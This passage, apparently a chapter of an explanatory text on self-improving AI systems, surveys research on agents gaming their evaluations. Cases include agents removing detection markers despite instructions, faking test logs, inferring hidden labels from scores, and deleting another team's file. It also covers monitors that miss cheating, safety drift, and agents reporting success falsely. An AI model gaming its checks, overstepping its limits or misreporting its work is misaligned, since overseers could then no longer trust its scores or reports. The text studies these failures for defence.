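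A model's decision also has to take effect. In one of the early mathematics sessions, the model said it was withdrawing its edit, but the software did not run the code in the model's final message, so the edit stayed in the saved files. Fan and colleagues counted the edit as withdrawn, but an automatic loop that loaded those files would have used the rejected weights.

The risk grows when an edited model judges later edits. Each night, the household agent reasons with the weights left by earlier edits, so accepting a bad edit could also impair its next decision. The mathematics sessions avoid this by always using the original model as the editor, but this means that no edit builds on an earlier success. SelfWrite lets the edited model write new candidates but uses a separate program to count the correct answers, so a bad edit can make the next candidates worse without changing how they are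 scored.

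## Gaming the test, and making the test harder to game

The need to keep a scorer out of a system's reach, as SelfWrite does, became clear long before language models. Around 1980, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that looked for new concepts and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery, and EURISKO used heuristics with a high worth more often. One new heuristic's worth soon rose almost to the maximum because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. Lenat, who described the case in 1983, could not see at first why it scored so highly.

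Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent, because the heuristics could change any part of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually blocked them from changing a small part of the code. Ganesan's research agent, built more than 40 years later, protects its scorers the same way.

### Three ways to raise a score without improving

A candidate can overfit, which means doing well on the visible cases but not on others like them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The agent wrote 2,900 lines that stored the test inputs and looked up the expected results. Shortcuts like this led to differences of up to 99 percentage points between scores on the visible tests and the hidden ones.

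A candidate can also exploit a flaw in the test itself, such as a missing requirement. Zhao and colleagues examined a much more serious compiler, 186,000 lines long, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed a standard set of more than 900 C programs and 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests, but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs, which a compiler should reject and this one accepted. The standard set contained only valid programs, so adding more valid programs would not have revealed the problem.

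Other tests check a requirement badly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a prompt edit that raised the share of explanations that a model judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit copied the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

Finally, a candidate can alter the measurement by changing the scorer, the data it reads or the record of results, as the EURISKO heuristic did. Putting the scorer out of the candidate's reach prevents this but doesn't prevent overfitting. Testing on new cases exposes overfitting, but a candidate that exploits a flaw in the original cases keeps its score if the new ones have the same flaw.

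### The missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine altered a measurement in an experiment meant to make it more honest. Sakana AI had noticed that the coding agent sometimes made up a tool's output instead of running the tool. In one case, the agent wrote a log showing that its unit tests had passed, although it had never run them. The log then became part of the text the agent worked from, so it treated its code as tested.

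The researchers asked the system to fix its made-up tool use. They wrote a scoring function that used special markers to detect it, and let the system modify itself to raise the score. Many of the resulting versions addressed the problem. Some removed the markers instead, although the researchers had explicitly told the system not to, and one of these reached a perfect score.

Judged by its score alone, this version would have looked like a complete success. The researchers noticed the trick because the system records every change and which version it modified, so they could read the edit that produced the score. People are also more likely to check a perfect score. An edit that disabled part of a scorer and raised the score by two points would be much easier to miss, especially among thousands of others.

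### Measured rates

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, measured how often gains on a visible score fail to carry over to a more realistic task. Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang of Weco AI had agents rewrite a piece of code for 100 steps, guided by the visible score, then tested the result on the realistic task, which the agents could not see. They counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score had improved and the realistic one had not. The agents rewrote other programs rather than themselves, but the loop of proposing, testing and selecting is the same.

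In 43 of the tasks, the agent had to speed up a graphics-processor kernel. As in the kernel test of AIDE², the visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden one was the training speed of a whole neural network that used it. Ten more tasks came from ALE-Bench, where the agent saw its results on a few test cases and the researchers used the full set. With three models, five versions of the agent and three repeats, the design adds up to about 2,400 runs. Over all of them, 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs counted as reward hacking. The rates for the basic version of the agent were:

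| Model | Kernel tasks | ALE-Bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The models with the lowest and highest reward hacking rates on kernels swapped places on ALE-Bench. The ALE-Bench order is uncertain because it comes from only ten tasks, but the table is still a reason not to treat reward hacking as a fixed trait of a model.

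These high rates include many honest failures. A kernel that runs faster alone counts as a hack if it fails to run inside a large program or makes no difference there. The rates measure how often a visible gain was worthless, which is the information a self-modifying system needs, but they don't show how often an agent cheated.

The problem grew with longer searches, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The study's abstract presents these figures as rates of reward hacking, while its results section describes them as the gap between success on visible and real tasks. Part of the rise may be automatic, because fewer runs have any visible gain after 10 steps, so fewer can have one that the realistic test does not confirm. But the extra steps clearly produced many such unconfirmed gains.

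SpecBench, a later and larger study by the same group, asks agents to build whole systems, from a small data parser to an operating system. Its visible tests check each feature separately, and its hidden tests combine features that the instructions already require. All the models came close to full marks on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores also grew with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Again, many of these agents had failed to make the parts work together, but selecting by visible score would still favour their programs.

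### How current models differ

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, comes closer to measuring cheating directly. It gives 20 models 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using.

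| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, which also reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's developer does not reliably predict its rate.

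Even the lowest rate could matter in a long self-modification run. Suppose that each candidate has a 0.8% chance of containing a cheat, independently of the others. Among 100 candidates, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 55%

At a rate of 4.1% per candidate, the chance that at least one candidate cheats is 98%. If the cheat raises the score, the acceptance rule will tend to select that candidate. The tracker's scenarios don't involve self-modification, so the rates in such a loop could be higher or lower. In AIDE², later agents produced fewer empty kernel speedups than the first one, which shows that the rates can fall.

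### Putting the evaluator out of reach

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a well-protected evaluator by giving a model 12 or 24 hours to build an agent for a type of task, such as competition mathematics or repairing software. The model could submit its agent for scoring on a development set as it worked, but a hidden test decided the final result.

The researchers kept the answers to both sets in a separate container, an isolated computing environment that the model could not open. Scoring on the hidden test required a secret code, which the researchers introduced only after the model had finished. All calls to other language models went through a gateway that enforced the budget. Afterwards, another model checked the code and the record of each run for cheating.

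The researchers ran each of 39 combinations of model and task three times. The auditing model flagged five of the 117 runs, and none of the five had raised its hidden test score by cheating. Two of the flagged runs, both by GPT-5.3-Codex, scored only 1.7% and 6.0%, while the same model's unflagged runs on those tasks scored between 25% and 41%. The barriers therefore kept cheating from raising hidden test scores, although models still attempted it.

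When Lu and colleagues asked models directly to find and exploit weaknesses in the evaluation, the models almost always refused. The researchers then withheld access that the finished agent would need, leaving no obvious legitimate way to do the task, and the models broke the rules in seven of eight runs. A model's refusal to cheat on request is therefore weak evidence about what it will do when honest work earns no score.

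### When the scores themselves leak information

An evaluator can be out of reach and still give away too much. At Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a research problem: how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to label its training examples. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

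PGR = (strong student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and had reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

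The correct labels were not on the agents' machines. An agent could send its predictions to a remote server for a score any number of times. The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They used accidental patterns in the mathematics and coding data, trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest, and worked out some of the hidden labels from the scores they received. On the coding data, they ran the programs to find out which were correct, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when the researchers blocked some, the agents found others.

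Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks appeared. One reason is that even among just 10 equally good candidates, the one with the luckiest random seed will usually score clearly above average.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried the discovered methods on data that had played no part in the search. The best one also worked on the mathematics and coding problems, and another worked only on mathematics. A third, tried in Anthropic's own training system, gained half a point, which was within the noise. So the agents had found some real improvements, but 0.97 is a poor guide to how well those would work elsewhere. Holding back a harder set of problems of the same type was not enough, because some of the accidental patterns also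 appeared there.

### Reading the records

Some cheating doesn't affect the score in any visible way but can be seen in the record of what the agent did. The record of a single run can be a million characters long, so developers increasingly have language models read them. The auditing model in the Meta-Agent Challenge agreed with a human reader on all eight of the runs without access, though eight is a small sample and most of those violations were clear. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses a model to read the full reasoning and actions of each run. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

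Meta's HackBench suggests how much a reader can miss. Yang Liang (2026), in the Chinese outlet DoNews, describes it as 169 long records, 41 with cheating that occurred naturally and 128 with cheating that the researchers inserted. An average record contains 264 commands, and typically only one is part of the cheat. The best reader, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cheating commands it found with the share of its flags that were correct. If those shares were equal, it missed about a third of the cheating commands, and about a third of its flags were wrong. A loop that only needs to reject bad candidates might do better, because deciding whether a run contains cheating is easier than identifying the exact command.

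*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program, rather than a reader, can detect when they are used. This gives reliable counts of how often the planted shortcuts are used, but it doesn't count any others.

An agent can also review its own record. The ICLR workshop study tested this by asking the model, at certain points, whether its search was exploiting the benchmark. On kernel tasks, a review after every new best score cut the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1%. On ALE-Bench, the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8% with the same review. Reviews at random points helped on kernel tasks when each step had a 15% chance of triggering one, but not at 10% or 20%. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so chance may account for some of it.

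Agents can copy a cheat from the record even after it has been caught. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The experiments tested teams rather than self-modifying systems, but the proposer in many self-modifying systems reads an archive of earlier candidates. A developer could keep rejected cheats in the records for auditors and hide them from the proposer.

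### Letting the test change as well

All these defences leave the evaluator unchanged. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed evaluator also limits improvement, because it eventually stops distinguishing between strong candidates. They compare a system with a fixed evaluator to a student who studies for one exam and stops after getting full marks. Their own long searches stalled, which fits this argument, although a search can also stall because the proposer has run out of useful edits. The argument applies best to tests with a maximum score, since a test of speed, for example, can keep distinguishing between candidates for much longer.

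Their remedy is to let the evaluator improve along with the agents. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. The danger is that a higher score may stop meaning anything. If the evaluator can change freely, the easiest way to raise scores may be to make it more lenient, as happened with the model that judged its own judgements. The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore changes evaluators only under strict conditions:

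1. The system keeps an archive of programs. Each contains agents that do a task, such as writing papers, evaluators for that task, such as paper reviewers, and a meta-agent that edits the whole program. The search chooses which program to edit by the pooled results of its descendants, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine.
2. During a stretch of the search called an epoch, a single frozen evaluator scores all the task agents, so their scores are comparable.
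3. Meanwhile, the edits also produce challengers to the evaluator. The system tests them on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers with known decisions to accept or reject.
4. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the highest cautious estimate of accuracy on the anchor takes over. In a tie, the old one stays.
5. If the evaluator changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one and ranks the archive again. It re-scores an old version only when the search returns to it.

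The cautious estimate is a low percentile of the range of accuracies that fit the results. At the 5th percentile, it is

estimate = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + right answers, 1 + wrong answers)

Suppose the current evaluator has judged 80 of 100 anchor examples correctly, which gives an estimate of 72.5%. A challenger with 17 out of 20 has a higher raw accuracy, 85%, but an estimate of only 67%, so it does not take over. With 85 out of 100, its estimate would be 78% and it would take over. This rule protects against challengers with little evidence, but it does not test whether the difference is real. A challenger with 81 out of 100 would also win, even though one extra correct answer is very weak evidence that it is better. The system also uses the same anchor for every replacement, so lucky results can accumulate.

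Erasing the old scores made a large difference. When Iacob and colleagues kept them, the ranking of the archive hardly changed after a replacement, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search. But erasing scores means repeating evaluations, so the epochs get longer as the run goes on. If each replacement point comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, a run of B evaluations needs at most about 2B repeats. If the evaluator could be replaced after every evaluation, the number of repeats would grow with the square of B.

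### Papers and proofs

Writing papers has no benchmark of its own, so the search depended entirely on its reviewers. Afterwards, four language-model reviewers judged papers by the best writers. The baseline was a similar search with a fixed reviewer.

| Reviewer | Baseline writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Red Queen writer, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's reviewer | 1% | 2% | 5% |
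| Reviewer from the Hyperagents work | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the baseline search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| The Red Queen system's own strict reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average acceptance | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The average nearly doubled, and most of the gain appeared with a similar amount of search. Even without the system's own reviewer, the average rises from 25.7% to 43.7% with the longer search. But acceptance rates vary so much between reviewers that these figures can't show whether the papers are any good. Sakana AI's reviewer rejected at least 95% of them. No human reviewed the papers, and training can produce errors that persuade several model judges at once, so some of the gain may be in persuasiveness.

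An additional rule produced the strict reviewer. Each time a reviewer was replaced, the system collected AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. This corrected the baseline reviewer's bias towards AI-written papers. The new reviewer accepted AI-written and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the known decisions, fewer than the lenient baseline reviewer did. Equal rates are only the right goal if the two groups of papers are equally good. The system also rewarded rejecting the collected papers without checking whether each one deserved rejection.

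The results in mathematics were narrower. The anchor here was a set of human grades for olympiad proofs, and three model graders marked the final proofs out of 7.

| Prover | Average mark | Marks of 6 or 7 | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 4.07 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Search with a fixed grader | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, first prover | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, longer search | 4.33 | 61.7% | 48.3% |

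The longer search produced the best average mark, but the hand-built prover earned full marks more often. Without the system's own grader on the panel, the two averages are nearly equal, at 4.03 and 4.08. Each prover received about 60 marks, and the hand-built prover got only four more full marks. The evidence is weaker still because three graders marked each proof, so those 60 marks cover only about 20 proofs. The experiment fits the idea that a changing grader helps a long search, but can't establish it.

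For programming tasks, which already have tests, the system used a changing code reviewer as an extra guide. Its best agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, compared with 75.0% for the baseline. Tests determined these scores, so they are the clearest evidence that the reviewer did more than raise other models' ratings.

A changing evaluator also makes progress harder to track. Scores drop whenever a stricter evaluator takes over and then climb again, so scores from different epochs cannot be compared. Iacob and colleagues had to return to a fixed panel to find out whether the last writer was better than the first.

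The anchor keeps the evaluator from drifting, but it also limits the evaluator to what the anchor can measure. A reviewer that judges past human papers well may still misjudge an unfamiliar kind of machine-written paper, and a better score on the anchor would not reveal that weakness. Iacob and colleagues suggest that later systems should use the anchor only as a guardrail and select evaluators for other goals as well, as they did with the rule against lenient reviewers. Somebody must then choose those goals, and the known answers cannot be used to check whether the choice was right.

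## Drift over many rounds and mistaken reports of progress

A loop can accept only well-tested gains and still produce an agent that nobody wanted, because each test covers only a few qualities and an edit can change others. Suppose that every accepted edit makes a coding agent slightly faster but also slightly more likely to skip a confirmation. The score rises each time and no single edit looks wrong, but after 100 rounds the agent may delete files without asking. Drift is this kind of gradual change over many rounds, which nobody intended in any of them.

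### How self-improvement erodes refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement with unintended and harmful results. They looked for it in systems that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps in which an agent calls its model).

To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues used Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself coding problems and Python checks the answers. The reward does not measure safety. They trained two Qwen models with 7 billion weights each for 200 steps and tested their responses to harmful requests every 10 steps. The share of safe responses fell gradually. In one Absolute Zero model, safety training afterwards raised it from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar decline in three families of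 models, from refusal rates of 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of self-improvement.

An agent can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a Qwen model with 480 billion weights, work on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. With those notes in its prompt, the share of requests for malicious code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material brought the refusal rate back up to 66.9%.

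Changes in memory can alter an agent's behavior suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent behaved safely until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and that it then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

The workflow experiment started from a single step that writes an answer. An optimiser spent 20 rounds improving it on ordinary programming problems and arrived at a workflow that makes three independent attempts and combines them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, and a refusal contains little detail. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three refuse only

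0.363³ = 4.8%

of the time, which is close to the measured rate. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so this is only a rough explanation, but it shows how a sensible change to a workflow can remove most refusals without making any single attempt less safe.

The results for tools are weaker evidence of drift. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents wrote a tool for a harmless job and could then reuse it in a second task where security mattered. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The experiment didn't compare the agents with earlier versions of themselves, so it shows that agents write and reuse insecure tools, but not that they become less safe over time.

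### Harmless experience and riskier agents

An agent can become less safe by drawing on memories of harmless work. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on seven models. The agents collected notes from ordinary web and household tasks, then retrieved the three most relevant notes for each new task. With these notes, every model carried out more harmful requests on all three safety benchmarks. On one set of web tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

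Longer prompts do not explain the rise. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%. A more likely cause is that notes from harmless work describe how to finish a task but rarely when to refuse one.

Zhao and colleagues also read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases on the household tasks, depending on the model, the change happened mainly because the notes had corrected the format of the agent's output. The agents had looked safe earlier because they could not produce a valid command. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in competence, which a developer could not see from the totals alone.

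Agents that also kept notes about requests they had refused carried out fewer harmful requests, but they began to refuse harmless ones too.

### Comparison with an unmodified copy

An agent that fails after modifying itself might have failed anyway. To check this, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared otherwise identical personal assistants with and without the ability to rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools. Self-modification raised the share of later tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%.

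In their most striking safety result, the modified assistants failed 316 of 720 tests and the copies failed none. This overstates the effect, because the researchers searched for tasks on which the modified assistant failed and its copy did not. Across all 3,435 task versions they tried in the search, the modified assistants failed 32% of the time and the copies 24%. Only the modified assistant failed in 514 cases, and only the copy failed in 242. Some cases in both groups are due to chance differences between runs, but the modifications clearly did more harm than good to safety.

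Some of the damage was in code. For example, one assistant wrote a tool that hid personal details only when asked to, instead of by default. A monitor that read one model's reasoning caught about 90% of the harmful outputs caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool.

Behaviour that isn't selected for can also improve. For example, AIDE²'s later research agents produced fewer empty speedups. An edit may raise the score by making the agent more careful in general. The notes in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues contained advice on finishing tasks, so they spread different habits.

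### Loss of variety

When a model trains on its own output, that output may also become less varied. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this problem, called model collapse, widely known in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated this for several generations. Rare material disappeared first, and the later text became repetitive.

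Sampling alone can cause a subject to disappear from a model's output. Suppose one story in 100 concerns lighthouses, and each new model learns only from 100 stories by the previous one. The chance that a set contains no lighthouse story is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no example to learn from, and no later round can bring the subject back. Keeping only the highest-scoring stories speeds up the loss if the judge prefers common subjects.

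The remedy is to keep some real data. When Shumailov and colleagues retained 10% of the original text in every generation, they saw only minor damage. Matthias Gerstgrasser and co-workers, also in 2024, showed why keeping everything helps. In a simple linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replaces the last. If all earlier data stays in the training set, round k supplies only 1/k of it and adds an error of about 1/k². The total, as a multiple of the first round's error, then never exceeds

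1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Keeping real data limits the damage from generated data, but it does not make a model better. This finding also does not cover a loop that keeps real data and then rewards only one style of answer.

### When the judge's standard moves

Drift is harder to notice if the evaluator changes as well. Many language-model judges follow a rubric that people or other models keep revising. Wahi's optimiser was meant to bring a code judge's ratings closer to those of experts, but in an early prototype it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the surrounding software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the experts' average than the judge's real ratings had been, so the system accepted the empty rubric as an improvement.

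A reader would notice a missing rubric but could miss a subtler edit. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, kept a judge's weights fixed and changed only its rubric. They measured how often the judge agreed with human preferences on the benchmark that guided the edits and on a second set of conversations of a different kind. The table gives the agreement on the second set for Qwen3-14B.

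| Benchmark and second set | Original rubric | Edited for the benchmark only | Edited to cause drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: Ultra-Real | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Helpfulness: Ultra-Creative | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| Harmlessness: SafeRLHF-RMB | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
| Harmlessness: Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

The large drops in the last column come from a deliberate search, so they show what a benchmark can miss rather than what usually happens. A language model revised the rubric to fix the judge's supposed mistakes, but the researchers had reversed the correct answers for the second set without telling the model. Agreement on the benchmark stayed about the same or rose. In blind comparisons, people and language models generally preferred the new rubrics, so reading the rubrics did not expose the problem.

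The middle column is closer to what an honest self-improvement loop would do. Agreement fell by 0.9 to 4.7 points in three of the four cases and rose by 2.4 points in the other. Editing a rubric against one benchmark therefore changes the standard the judge applies elsewhere, but not always for the worse.

Models trained on a shifted standard can pick up the shift. Ding and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, one on preferences from the original rubric and the other on preferences from a deliberately shifted version. An independent judge preferred the second copy's answers only 40% to 42% of the time on the new kinds of conversation. When training and testing both used the benchmark's prompts, the figures were 43% for helpfulness and 34% for harmlessness, even though the judge still agreed with people on the benchmark as often as before. Requiring each edit to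 pass an additional benchmark reduced the 9.5-point drop on Ultra-Real to 4.3 points but left the 27.9-point drop on SafeRLHF-RMB unchanged.

### Telling drift from intended change

An agent's refusal rate can fall because it refuses fewer harmless requests, which a developer may want, or because it has become more willing to help with harmful ones. A single refusal score does not show which has happened. To recognise drift, developers have to write down what they want each round to change and check the other qualities they care about, using the same questions, judge and rubric every time.

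The comparison should be with the original version, not the previous one. In the experiments that *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* describes, refusals fell by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps, which is at most 0.1 points per step, or one request in 1,000. A rule that allowed each step to lose one point would have accepted nearly all of them. It also helps to test the original version again each time and calculate

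drift = current version's result today − original version's result today

because a change in the judge or the test environment would then affect both results.

Frequent checks also help to find the cause. Shao and colleagues tested the customer-service agent every ten rounds, so they had only ten rounds of logs to search for the refund that changed its behaviour. Safety has to be checked separately from performance on old tasks, because a system can keep that performance and still lose its safety constraints (*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

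Developers may then want to reject any candidate that fails a check. That protects the quality the check measures, but the system is now selecting for changes that pass, and some may pass in unintended ways. Developers therefore have to keep some checks out of the acceptance rule and use them only to detect drift.

### Can models tell when they have failed?

The system's own reports are an easier alternative to outside checks, but they tend to be too favourable. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A fresh agent running on the same model then read the finished code, without running the tests, and estimated the chance that it was correct.

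| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Chance of rating a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

For a self-modifying system, the last column matters more than the inflated averages. An agent that adds 40 points to every estimate would still choose correctly between two versions of itself, because the error cancels out. If it rated failures as highly as successes, it would choose almost at random, which corresponds to about 50% in that column. The models' estimates from before they started work ranked the tasks slightly better, possibly because plausible-looking code raises confidence even when it fails, but the differences were not statistically significant.

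Watching the work in progress did not help much. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate, but it fell about as much for successful attempts as for failed ones. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that Claude Sonnet models instead grew more confident as they worked on a related benchmark. The two results need not conflict, because the models in that study rated their own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to read the record.

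Experiencing failure helps some models choose which tasks to attempt. Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine coding contracts, with tasks chosen so that the model could solve about half. Each contract paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept roughly half of the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and roughly broke even. On single coding tasks, more capable Claude models overestimated themselves less, but this trend did not appear in the GPT and Llama families.

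Overconfidence persists in newer models. On a set of command-line tasks in *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Qwen3.5-9B also submitted an edit to its own weights that ruined its mathematical ability. A larger Qwen model withdrew several edits after seeing measured results, so a model that predicts its own success poorly may still make sound decisions when the loop tests its edits.

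### Research agents that announce success too early

An agent's written report can mislead the next round even if the measurements are correct. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to have language models turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper, and three attempts failed. The agents repeatedly reported success despite obvious failures, and when writing papers they described ordinary work as the first of its kind.

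Trehan and Chopra traced part of the problem to how information passed between agents. The agent that evaluated an experiment read a summary by the agent that had run it, not the raw logs, so an optimistic summary became the evidence for the next decision. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agent similarly wrote a false log of passing tests and then relied on it. In both cases, software that takes the results directly from the test program would keep a false report from becoming evidence.

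*ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to improve a reinforcement-learning method. The agent wrote that its "pipeline is in strong state" when its average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was meant to beat. It made such statements after a code change or the launch of a job, before it had any result to support them. It then spent time tuning a method that did not work.

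More recent models still leave out bad news. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Better conduct during a task does not guarantee a fuller report afterwards, so developers have to measure the two separately. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers also complained that the models ended tasks too early, though OpenAI believes that some of the testers had missed late improvements.

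### Is this self-deception?

People sometimes call such cases self-deception. The word is useful if it means only that a system's own assessment shows an improvement and an outside measure does not, whatever the system believes or intends. Even in this sense, it covers several causes that need different remedies.

The simplest explanation is honest error. A model with too little evidence will misjudge some results, but it should be too pessimistic about as often as it is too optimistic. The errors that Kaddour and colleagues measured leaned toward optimism. For tasks that failed, 62% of the estimates gave at least a 70% chance of success, while for tasks that succeeded, only 11% gave less than 30%. A model used to easier tasks could honestly expect too much at first. But in the contract experiment, the models learned the outcome of every attempt, and after failing about half of them, all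 the models still expected to succeed more than half the time.

A shared blind spot is a weakness that affects both the work and the check. Self-graded training gave the clearest example, because the judge accepted most wrong answers until it had to write down its own answer first. The forecasts also fit this explanation. Before starting work, all three models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues made the same prediction about success on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the optimism, because GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both overestimated success whether the code was their own or another model's. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than other models' code, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own.

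The remaining possibility is that the model has the information that its work failed but leaves it out because training rewarded cheerful reports more highly. If so, a direct request to look for faults should lower its estimates mainly for code that fails. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 12 points for failing code and 11 for working code, which gives no sign that it was withholding anything. Claude's estimates fell more for failing code (16 points versus 8), as did Gemini's (18 versus 5), but those differences were not statistically significant. Agents told to find bugs also took nearly twice as many steps, so they may have discovered new faults instead of disclosing known ones.

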